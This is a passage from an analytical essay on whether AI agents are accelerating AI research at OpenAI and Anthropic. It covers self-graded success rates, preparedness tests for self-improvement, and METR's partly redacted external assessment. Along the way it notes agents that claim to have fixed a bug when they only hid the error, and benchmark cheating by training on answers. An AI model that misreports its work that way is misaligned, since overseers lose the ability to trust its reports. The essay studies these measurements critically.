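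OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Codex, and it used the 3.1 figure as an example from its own staff in *The work now within reach*, a September essay about why customers will spend more on AI as they find more value in it. A similar dispute had followed a paper the company published in June on its employees' use of Codex. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* reported that the share using Codex had risen from roughly 40% to nearly 98% since August 2025, but objected that all the numbers came from the company selling the product.

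But the September post includes details that a company trying only to impress customers would mostly have left out. OpenAI reported how often people had to step in, noted that growing computing power might explain some of its results, and admitted that it didn't know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. It also warned that the overall pace of progress "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics", because research has many possible bottlenecks. These admissions make the individual figures easier to trust, but they don't establish what counted as meeting the intern goal.

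OpenAI argues for publishing the data on the grounds that the public can't have an informed debate about advanced AI without knowing how it is changing research inside the companies that build it. Kevin Liu, who announced the data on X, wrote that recursive self-improvement would by default "only be seen inside a few frontier AI labs" (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*). OpenAI wants other laboratories to disclose similar data and hopes the field will agree on common ways to measure it. It also thinks the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

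This is a good argument for releasing the data, and the November follow-up suggests that OpenAI meant it. The self-grading objection is a reason to go further. If the public needs these figures to decide how fast AI development should go, it also needs some assurance that a laboratory can't make its progress look faster or slower by changing a definition.

### What an outside check would need

Gear Live suggests ignoring the spending on agents and watching what OpenAI releases. In its view, better models arriving faster would settle whether AI is speeding up AI research. Anyone can do this, but faster releases could also come from more chips or more staff. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, explains in a July note that estimating how much progress is due to AI also requires estimating how much human researchers and extra computing power contributed. Release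 dates are also a late signal, because the improvement shows up only once the model exists.

Popular AI proposes measuring instead how much agent activity leads to valid experiments, how many of those results survive evaluation, and how many lead to an improvement worth adding to a model. OpenAI could collect these numbers fairly easily, and an auditor could check a sample of them without publishing the research. The numbers would show whether the extra activity was producing anything, but not what the same researchers could have done without agents.

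That would require assigning the tools at random. People at OpenAI decide for themselves how much to use agents and for which jobs, so the heaviest users may be people who would have run more experiments anyway. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem. METR gave every participant eight hours of active working time to make the same script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster. It randomly assigned each person either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

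The pilot compared two models, so it didn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it. It also used a single task with an obvious score. But OpenAI could run a similar test on its own research, where some teams keep their usual agents for a month, others use older ones, and all have the same computing budget. This would slow the company's progress somewhat, which is probably the main reason to doubt that it will volunteer.

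Checking whether OpenAI has an AI research intern is easier than measuring how much the intern speeds up research. Outsiders would need a set of well-defined tasks that OpenAI had not selected, including many that take a few days, and a pass mark fixed in advance. They would also need to record every human intervention and use graders who did not know whether a person or an agent had done the work. First Proof's organisers did much of this for mathematics in June.

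Such a test takes a lot of expert time when the tasks are long. If two skilled people attempted each of 30 three-day tasks to measure how long they take, that would require 180 days of work. If an agent completed half of the tasks, the standard error would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 percentage points, so the test could barely distinguish a 50% success rate from one of 65%. OpenAI can get evidence with much less work from the thousands of jobs its researchers already give to agents, many of which leave a record of whether they worked.

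## Which research tasks OpenAI's agents finish without help

OpenAI uses an AI system to grade the tasks that its researchers give to coding agents. By its estimate, agents in October 2026 finished, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. These figures are better evidence for the intern claim than running time or spending, because they count finished work. But they depend on automated grading and on which tasks researchers chose to hand over.

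### How OpenAI grades real requests

For its September report, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts items into categories, to sort its researchers' sessions with coding agents. The classifier estimated how long a person would have needed for each task and judged whether the coding agent had succeeded. OpenAI counted only the tasks whose outcome it could establish.

Suppose a researcher asks an agent why a training run keeps crashing after 10,000 steps. The agent changes one line of code and the next run gets past that point, so anyone reading the record can see that the fix worked. If the researcher closes the session without restarting the run, a reader can't tell whether the fix worked, and OpenAI leaves the session out. OpenAI also leaves out any point on its graph based on fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 people, so that a few jobs or one enthusiastic user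 can't create a trend.

Leaving out uncertain sessions can change the success rate a lot. If 40 sessions out of 100 clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain, the published rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. A session may be uncertain because the researcher stopped replying, either after giving up on the agent or after getting a useful answer. Tasks with a clear outcome are more likely to come with tests that the agent can run on its own work, so the published rate is probably somewhat too high for research as a whole.

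The classifier can also misjudge the sessions it does grade. An agent may report that it has fixed a bug when it has only hidden the error message, and the classifier may count that session as a success. If the classifier counted one failure in ten as a success and one success in ten as a failure, a measured success rate of 35% would correspond to a true rate of about 31%, but a measured rate of 13% would correspond to only about 4%. Errors like these inflate low rates the most, so they would make progress look slower than it was.

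The human times are also estimates, and they describe the size of the job, whether or not the agent finished it. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used similar estimates in *The Shift to Agentic AI* to study Codex users more widely. They found that the share of individual users who made at least one request estimated to take an experienced person more than eight hours had grown nearly tenfold since the start of the year. People were clearly asking for bigger jobs, but the number of requests doesn't show how many the agents completed.

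### Six phases of AI research

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a list that Epoch AI had published in June. Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs and their tasks. The tasks in its entry closest to an AI researcher, such as analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, are too vague to be much use here. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty narrower tasks, which three researchers compiled from earlier studies and their own brainstorming.

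The tasks fall into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. In the earlier example of an agent that fails too often on long tasks, a researcher decides that the problem deserves a week of work and designs a comparison between full records and summaries. An intern could then build the summariser, run the agent 400 times, analyse the results and communicate them to colleagues.

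Epoch AI also rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (little or no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it does most of the task from a broad request, while a person supervises and corrects it. OpenAI's intern could be at either level, because "human direction" can be close or loose. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and suggests that laboratories classify their own usage records instead, which is what OpenAI did.

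OpenAI sorted its agents' output into categories and measured it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Between January and August, output grew in every category, including technical help and monitoring. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and kept growing, while high-level planning still made up a minimal share in August.

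A share of tokens is a poor measure of influence, though, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence while its code may run to thousands of lines. An agent could affect many decisions while producing little text about them. Still, OpenAI says people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The small amount of planning text is consistent with that.

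People also still did most of the design work, but this may be changing. According to The Rundown AI, researchers OpenAI interviewed for its November follow-up credited humans with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas. Codex's help could have been anything from suggesting an insight to running the experiment that revealed it, so this is only weak evidence that agents can design research.

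Epoch AI also warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list of today's tasks would not capture. For instance, an agent may not need to write a memo about its results if it can pass them to other agents in another form. This matters less for an intern, who joins a process that people have already organised.

### More success by July, but with frequent help

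OpenAI grouped tasks by the estimated time a human would need to complete them. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several of these groups, though the successes included tasks that agents completed with help. Over the last six months of the data, people had stepped in at least once in most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded, and OpenAI found that agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex.

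OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for human help, since people direct the work. Many supervisors would worry about a human intern who never asked a question during a day-long task. But how much time an agent saves depends heavily on the type of help it needs. A researcher who answers one question can spend the rest of the day on something else. If the agent may go wrong at any moment without noticing, the researcher has to keep checking, even if they correct it only once. A count of tasks with "one or more" interventions doesn't separate these cases.

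The effect of interruptions also changes when a researcher runs several agents at once. Suppose each of four agents needs help once during an eight-hour task, and each interruption takes half an hour of the researcher's time. The researcher spends two hours helping and may get four days' worth of work in return. If each agent needs help four times, the researcher spends the whole day helping them.

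### The November figures

OpenAI's November follow-up counted tasks that agents had finished without any human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

| Type of task | Period | Finished without help |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | March | 23% |
| Two to four hours of human work | October | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | March | 13% |
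| Four to eight hours of human work | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing code for model inference and serving | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |

Inference is the use of a trained model to produce answers. In the description published with Udinmwen's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), TechRadar reports that agents fail 75% of "complex inference coding tasks". However, the 25% success rate counts only tasks that agents finished without help, so the other 75% may include tasks that an agent finished after a person stepped in.

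If more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed help in October, an unaided success rate of 35% would imply that agents completed over 70% of these tasks with or without help. The real total may well be lower, because OpenAI had updated its method since September and agents probably needed less help by October. Even so, a laboratory could get a lot of useful work from agents that don't finish most of their longer tasks alone.

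TechRadar's headline also attributed daily bills of $23,000 to "top researchers". EconoTimes reports that this was the 90th percentile at list prices, so one researcher in ten used at least that much. The figure had more than doubled since September, while the median had risen by 62%, so the gap between heavy and typical users widened, at least over that period. OpenAI said that some of the increase could come from more expensive models and changes in how models and harnesses behave.

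The rise in success rates since March has a similar problem, because researchers may have changed what they delegate. In the table, the success rate is 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code. If a quarter of the jobs were monitoring and the rest were serving code, the overall rate would be 38.5%. If monitoring grew to 60% of the jobs, the overall rate would rise to 57.4%, even if the agents hadn't improved at either task.

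OpenAI's September data suggest that something like this happened, since monitoring was one of the categories that had grown most noticeably. But researchers were also delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would have lowered the success rate and hidden some of the agents' improvement. The figures alone can't show which effect was larger. Better models very likely contributed something, since GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on a fixed set of research problems, where a change in the mix of tasks can't explain the improvement.

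Success at monitoring is also hard to interpret without knowing how often something goes wrong. If 80 of 100 training runs are healthy, an agent that always reports "no problem" is right 80% of the time but detects no faults. If most of the runs in OpenAI's sample had faults that the agent needed to find, 79% is impressive. Epoch AI's version of the task also requires restoring the run to a healthy state, which is harder than raising an alarm. An agent that does this reliably would save researchers a lot of time and computing power.

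Serving code is harder to check because it may have to run fast across many chips and handle thousands of requests at once. A version that passes a small test can still fail under heavy use. Pachocki's April contrast between contest programs and real software applies here too.

When agents succeed only about half the time, someone also has to check which attempts failed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) looked instead at the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. In one comparison, Naam puts an estimate extrapolated from benchmarks at 26.7 hours, 133 times the estimate from OpenAI's internal data. The internal estimate would therefore be about 12 minutes.

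That is a long way from a few days, but 80% may be an unfair standard for real requests, because some of them are impossible, as Naam's critics have pointed out. A researcher may ask an agent to make an unworkable idea work, or to find a bug in code when the fault is in a chip. A good intern would eventually report the problem, but if an agent did the same, the classifier might still record a failure. If a quarter of the requests in some band were impossible and the classifier counted them all as failures, even a perfect agent could not reach 80%.

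The September text gives no success rate for tasks longer than eight hours, although OpenAI's intern has to handle some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By a rough calculation, if a three-day task consists of three independent one-day parts, and an agent has a 35% chance of finishing each part without help, its chance of finishing all three is about 4%. The parts of a real project aren't independent, and a researcher who checks the work each evening can correct that day's mistakes. Such help might raise the chance for each part to 70%, which would raise the chance of finishing all three to 34%. The intern claim is much easier to believe for supervised tasks than for tasks that nobody checks until the end.

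### OpenAI's tests for self-improvement

OpenAI also assesses how well its models do AI research under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage the most serious risks from its models. The framework has categories for AI self-improvement, biological and chemical weapons, and cybersecurity, each with two thresholds, High and Critical.

In the April 2025 version of the framework, a model reaches High in self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it either by an agent that outperforms human research scientists or by several months of progress fast enough to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

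GPT-6 Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity, not in self-improvement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this first among seven points about the launch, none of which concerns self-improvement. The self-improvement results are in the model's safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, three days before OpenAI announced the intern.

OpenAI uses five tests in this category. The test closest to an intern's work uses 41 bugs from the company's own research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. OpenAI chose debugging because an undetected bug wastes computing power and delays every later result. Finding a bug also usually means searching through a lot of information without building anything new, so OpenAI expects models to become good at it relatively early.

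The set includes six tasks in which the model must rediscover misaligned behaviour, or a faulty training environment, that OpenAI had found in a real experiment. The model isn't told what to look for, so these tasks leave more to its judgment than a request to fix a known crash.

Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of 41 bugs. OpenAI called this a meaningful improvement on Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but said it was still below the "indicative threshold" for High. Each bug is worth about 2.4 percentage points and the standard error is roughly 6.5 points, so a somewhat different selection of bugs could have changed the score noticeably.

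The other tests cover narrower engineering skills. In one, the model writes kernels, the small programs that carry out basic calculations on a chip, for OpenAI's own hardware. The kernels have to give correct results and run faster than a baseline. In another, the model gets one GPU and tries to speed up the training of a small language model. Its score is the share of the original training time that it removes:

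score = (*t*_baseline − *t*_trial) / *t*_baseline, with a minimum of 0.

A model that cuts training time from 60 minutes to 30 scores 50%. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline. Astra did better than Sol on this test, but OpenAI pointed out that the task is small and doesn't show that a model could design and run the training of a leading system.

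A third engineering test, PostTrainBench Lite, gives the agent a model that has only been pretrained. The agent has five hours and one GPU to improve the model's score on a particular benchmark, and has to choose the data, the training method and the settings. It gets full marks for matching a version that the model's developers have trained to follow instructions. If the starting model scores 20 points on the benchmark, the developers' version 60 and the agent's version 50, the agent has closed three quarters of the gap and scores 75%. Another language model checks for cheating, such as training on the answers, and sets the score to zero if it finds any.

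The last test, MLE-Bench Revised, contains 72 machine-learning competition problems. OpenAI ranks each solution against a set of good solutions it produced with extra test-time compute. The agent can submit up to three attempts and see their results, so it can improve its work.

OpenAI adopted this group of tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because models had nearly reached the maximum score on an older test. Another old test turned out to include problems that were impossible to solve under the test conditions. OpenAI could remove those problems from a test, but its researchers may still ask agents to do impossible tasks in their actual work.

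This may partly explain why Astra fixed 78% of bugs that had taken people hours to days, while agents finished only 35% of real four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. Researchers had eventually found the cause of every bug in the test. Real requests also include many jobs other than debugging, some of them vague, and researchers may use older or cheaper models for them.

### An intern that falls short of High

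OpenAI can consistently say that it has an automated research intern while its main model scores below High in self-improvement, because High requires the ability of a mid-career engineer, who needs less direction than an intern and can take responsibility for a larger part of a project. The threshold also concerns the effect on every researcher, while the intern definition requires only that a system can carry out certain tasks. A system could fix a three-day bug and still fall well short of High if it failed at most other jobs or took too long to supervise.

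The median respondent to the November survey would trade 40% of their team's headcount for agents. In a team of ten, the agents would be worth four colleagues to the remaining six, or two thirds of a colleague each. This also suggests that the agents fall short of the framework's High level, which describes an assistant worth a whole mid-career engineer to each researcher. The comparison is rough because the framework compares researchers with their own work in 2024, when they already had some AI tools. According to EconoTimes, the median respondent would alternatively have given up 30% of the team's computing power, which is harder to convert into engineers.

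The debugging result is some of the better evidence for Pachocki's claim that AI is nearing the level of a research intern. The work was real, many of the tasks were the right size for an intern, and the score doesn't depend on which jobs researchers felt comfortable delegating that month. But OpenAI chose the bugs and ran the test, which covers only one kind of research work. The other four tests add coding, training and data analysis, but OpenAI sets the goal in each, so they provide almost no evidence about whether the agents can decide what to work on.

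OpenAI benefits from a generous definition of an intern, because announcing one attracts customers and investors, and from a demanding definition of High, because a model that reaches it has to meet stricter security requirements. The second incentive was weaker than usual with Astra, because its Critical rating in cybersecurity had already led OpenAI to encrypt the stored model, isolate it more strictly and monitor all its work with tools. A High rating for self-improvement would probably have added little to these requirements.

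## Anthropic's figures on its own research and METR's check of them

In June 2026, three months before OpenAI announced its intern, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which included several experiments on how well Claude does AI research. Like OpenAI, Anthropic chose and graded its own tests. But starting in August, it also let the independent evaluator METR spend eleven weeks examining how fast its models were improving and why.

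### Tasks with a clear score

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The rewritten code has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

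If the original code took an hour to run, Opus 4's version would take 20 minutes, the researcher's 15 minutes and Mythos Preview's 69 seconds. OpenAI's similar test measures the percentage of running time that a model removes, so these results would score 67%, 75% and 98% on it. Mythos Preview's 52-fold speed-up depends heavily on how slow the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up for training real models. The comparison with a person on the same code is more useful. In less than a year, Claude went from doing slightly worse than a researcher who had half a day or more for the task to doing far better.

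This is strong evidence about one part of an intern's job, where someone else has set the goal and timing the code gives a quick and fairly reliable measure of each attempt. Most research experiments give slower and noisier results.

Anthropic gave its agents more freedom in a project it published in April. They had to find out whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem people will face if they have to supervise models more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the gap the agents closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those levels were 60 and 80 points on a test, a method that brought the strong model to 70 would close half the gap.

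Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents worked in parallel, shared their findings and recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 worth of computing. Two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours, so the agents spent about ten times as many. Still, $18,000 is not much for a research project, and the agents designed every experiment themselves.

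The agents went beyond an intern's assignment in that they received a problem instead of a particular idea to carry out. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Agents that run many experiments against one score can produce a method that works for that score and little else, so a researcher would have to test the method in other settings before relying on it.

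Anthropic also graded its employees' real Claude Code sessions. A Claude judge counted a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. One of these tasks began when a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then confirmed a fix. Claude took about two hours to do what Anthropic considered two to three days' work.

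Anthropic's 76% is hard to compare with the 35% that OpenAI later reported for four-to-eight-hour tasks, because Anthropic sorted its tasks by how open-ended they were, not by how long they would take a person. An open-ended question may need only an hour's work. Like OpenAI's figure, Anthropic's is also weakened by its use of an AI grader and a changing mix of tasks.

### Choosing the next step

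To test Claude's judgment, Anthropic reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which one of its researchers and Claude were investigating something open-ended, such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. It found 129 moments when the researcher started to go off course. It then showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

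Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time.

This doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because the test used moments when the researcher's next step had been poor, and many ordinary suggestions would have been better. Anthropic acknowledges this, and it ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time in those cases.

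How often Claude would have a better idea than a researcher in normal work depends on how often researchers go wrong. If one decision in ten starts a detour, Claude would have the better idea about 24% of the time (0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%). Researchers also can't follow Claude's advice only on the decisions that start detours, because they can't tell in advance which ones those are.

The second set of moments also makes it less likely that the judge was biased towards Claude, since a biased judge would have preferred Claude's suggestions there too. But nobody carried out the suggestions, so the judge had to guess how they would have turned out.

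The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone because both models faced the same moments. Each figure has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The improvement is in fairly small decisions within an investigation that a person had already chosen. Anthropic says large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals, which is also the ability Pachocki uses to distinguish an intern from an automated researcher.

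### Asking researchers how much faster they are

In the March poll, which gave the median estimate of four times as much output, Anthropic asked its research staff to consider only the kinds of projects they would have worked on even without AI. Probably few of them had worked without AI recently, so they had to imagine how much they would have produced without it. Anthropic admits that many respondents may not have thought carefully about what the question covered.

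In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was very low, but based this on other evidence and thought the survey showed little. A poll of 130 people has a more reasonable sample size, but the question is still hard to answer.

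An experiment would provide better evidence, but experiments are becoming hard to run. In February, METR (2026) reported that more developers were declining to join its study of AI's effect on their speed because they did not want to work without AI. AI may well help these developers most, so the study probably understates the benefit. METR also couldn't reliably measure how long each task took when developers ran several agents at once. In its own survey work, METR (2026) calls surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence.

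Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to use Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code to calculate how much coding agents have raised researchers' output. If each line is as good and concise as before, standard economic models imply that the agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The assumption about the code is also doubtful, since Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure overstates the gain.

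### How METR measured the pace of progress

A researcher can work much faster without producing better models any sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore compares how quickly the models were improving with how quickly they had improved between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR worked on the check from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. METR controlled the methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests.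 Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so researchers can compare models even when the newer ones score near the maximum on older tests. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

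METR could also include models that Anthropic never released. In August, for example, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported on an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than the company's best public one. METR dated such models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, which is when the models could start to speed up research.

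Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old pace. A faster pace would increase a company's lead every month, not just once. The scores of the newer internal models make a lasting change more plausible and raise the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to 1.9.

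The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but according to Brinsa it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index places easy and hard tasks on one scale, and the estimated speed also depends on how far apart it puts the hard ones. With different assumptions about this and other details, METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly close to saturation, so fewer tasks can distinguish the newest models.

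When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like acceleration.

Most of METR's team nevertheless concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on clearly specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. They based this judgment partly on public benchmark data and partly on evidence they could not publish.

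### How much of the gain is due to AI

METR thought that AI caused most of the acceleration in October, perhaps 80%, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72. Without AI, progress would then be about 1.18 times as fast as before, so AI makes it about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

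The cause seems to have changed over the year. METR believes that factors other than AI probably contributed a lot in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the gain came from AI. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they now tried far more of them.

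In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how this estimate could be true while models improve twice as fast, though the two figures seem incompatible. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see its unredacted version.

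A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on how well the training methods use that power. Suppose each had contributed half of Anthropic's earlier progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the methods must improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Researchers need to run experiments to find better methods, and those experiments need computing power too. In a simple model where labour and computing power matter equally,

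pace of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

If the computing power for experiments doesn't change, researchers must do nine times as much work to improve the methods three times as fast. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research speeds up. By the same calculation, if researchers really got four times as much done, as the March poll reported, their methods would improve twice as fast and their models only 1.5 times as fast (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2).

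Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that the computing power for experiments probably did change. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but experiments are a separate use of chips. If AI helps researchers test more ideas, a company has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. With four times the labour, progress is about 2.1 times as fast if computing power stays the same, and four times as fast if computing power also quadruples.

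Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration when the extra chips are counted separately, and that regulators who want to slow AI progress should consider limiting computing power for research. The argument is based on Anthropic's incentives, which are weaker evidence than a record of how it used its chips. The disagreement is also partly about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had given its researchers more experiments worth running, then AI still caused some of the acceleration that Tadepalli attributes to computing power.

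METR also found that AI could not yet make major advances by itself in the parts of model training that matter most, but researchers reported "signs of life", so this may soon change. For now, most of the gain seems to come from people working with AI, as one would expect if Anthropic's agents were at about the level of OpenAI's research intern.

### The evidence Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, key measurements from stages of model development, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential details that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still say which conclusions depended on redacted material.

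Some of the most important conclusions are therefore the hardest to check. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers it significant that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks and METR's reasons for attributing most of the gain to AI. Outsiders can debate the benchmark trend, but they can't check much of the rest.

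Brinsa quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, as saying that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern about a training method, but a less convincing reason for telling the public so little when Anthropic's own safety policy depends on what METR was checking. Anthropic could let a second outside group see the same evidence under the same confidentiality rules and say whether it agrees with METR.

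METR also disclosed reasons for caution about its own work. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Halfway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion.

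### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages the most serious risks from its models. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 has a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic meets it if the company observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and if the cause is plausibly the automation of research rather than faster growth in computing power or other resources.

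In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

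This wording was important because Anthropic's threshold is exactly 2, and a figure of 1.97 with wide uncertainty is no evidence that the true value is below 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models that existed on 15 July were low, but said those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

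In early November, Anthropic warned investors in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones.

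The policy allows this because either observed or expected acceleration is enough to meet the threshold. Including expected acceleration can also give a company more time to prepare, but it let Anthropic acknowledge that it had met the threshold without accepting that its current models had already doubled the pace.

METR's estimate doesn't quite settle that question either, because METR and the policy use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained period before AI helped much. Suppose models gained 10 points a year on average over METR's period and now gain 19. If they had once sustained 12 points a year before AI helped much, the current pace would be 1.9 times METR's baseline but only about 1.6 times the policy's.

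### The missing check of OpenAI

Unlike OpenAI's September announcement, METR's assessment estimates whether a company that relies on agents is producing better models sooner. It gives a range of estimates, including some from analyses that found hardly any acceleration. The assessors did not work for the company and could say when it had withheld something.

As of early December 2026, METR's list of published work includes no similar assessment of OpenAI. It does include a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and a three-week test, conducted with a Redwood Research employee, of OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. Neither was an estimate of how much AI is speeding up OpenAI's research.

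METR's findings at Anthropic make OpenAI's account of faster research more believable, since the two companies work in similar ways. But the findings can't confirm that OpenAI met its September goal, because METR measured how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, not whether an agent could reliably finish a three-day assignment.

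## Outside tests of task length and choice of experiments

Each of Pachocki's two measures, length of independent work and specificity of the task, now has an outside test. METR estimates the length of task that a model can finish without help. The TasteVal benchmark tests how well a model chooses experiments when given a goal but not told what to try.

### How METR measures a time horizon

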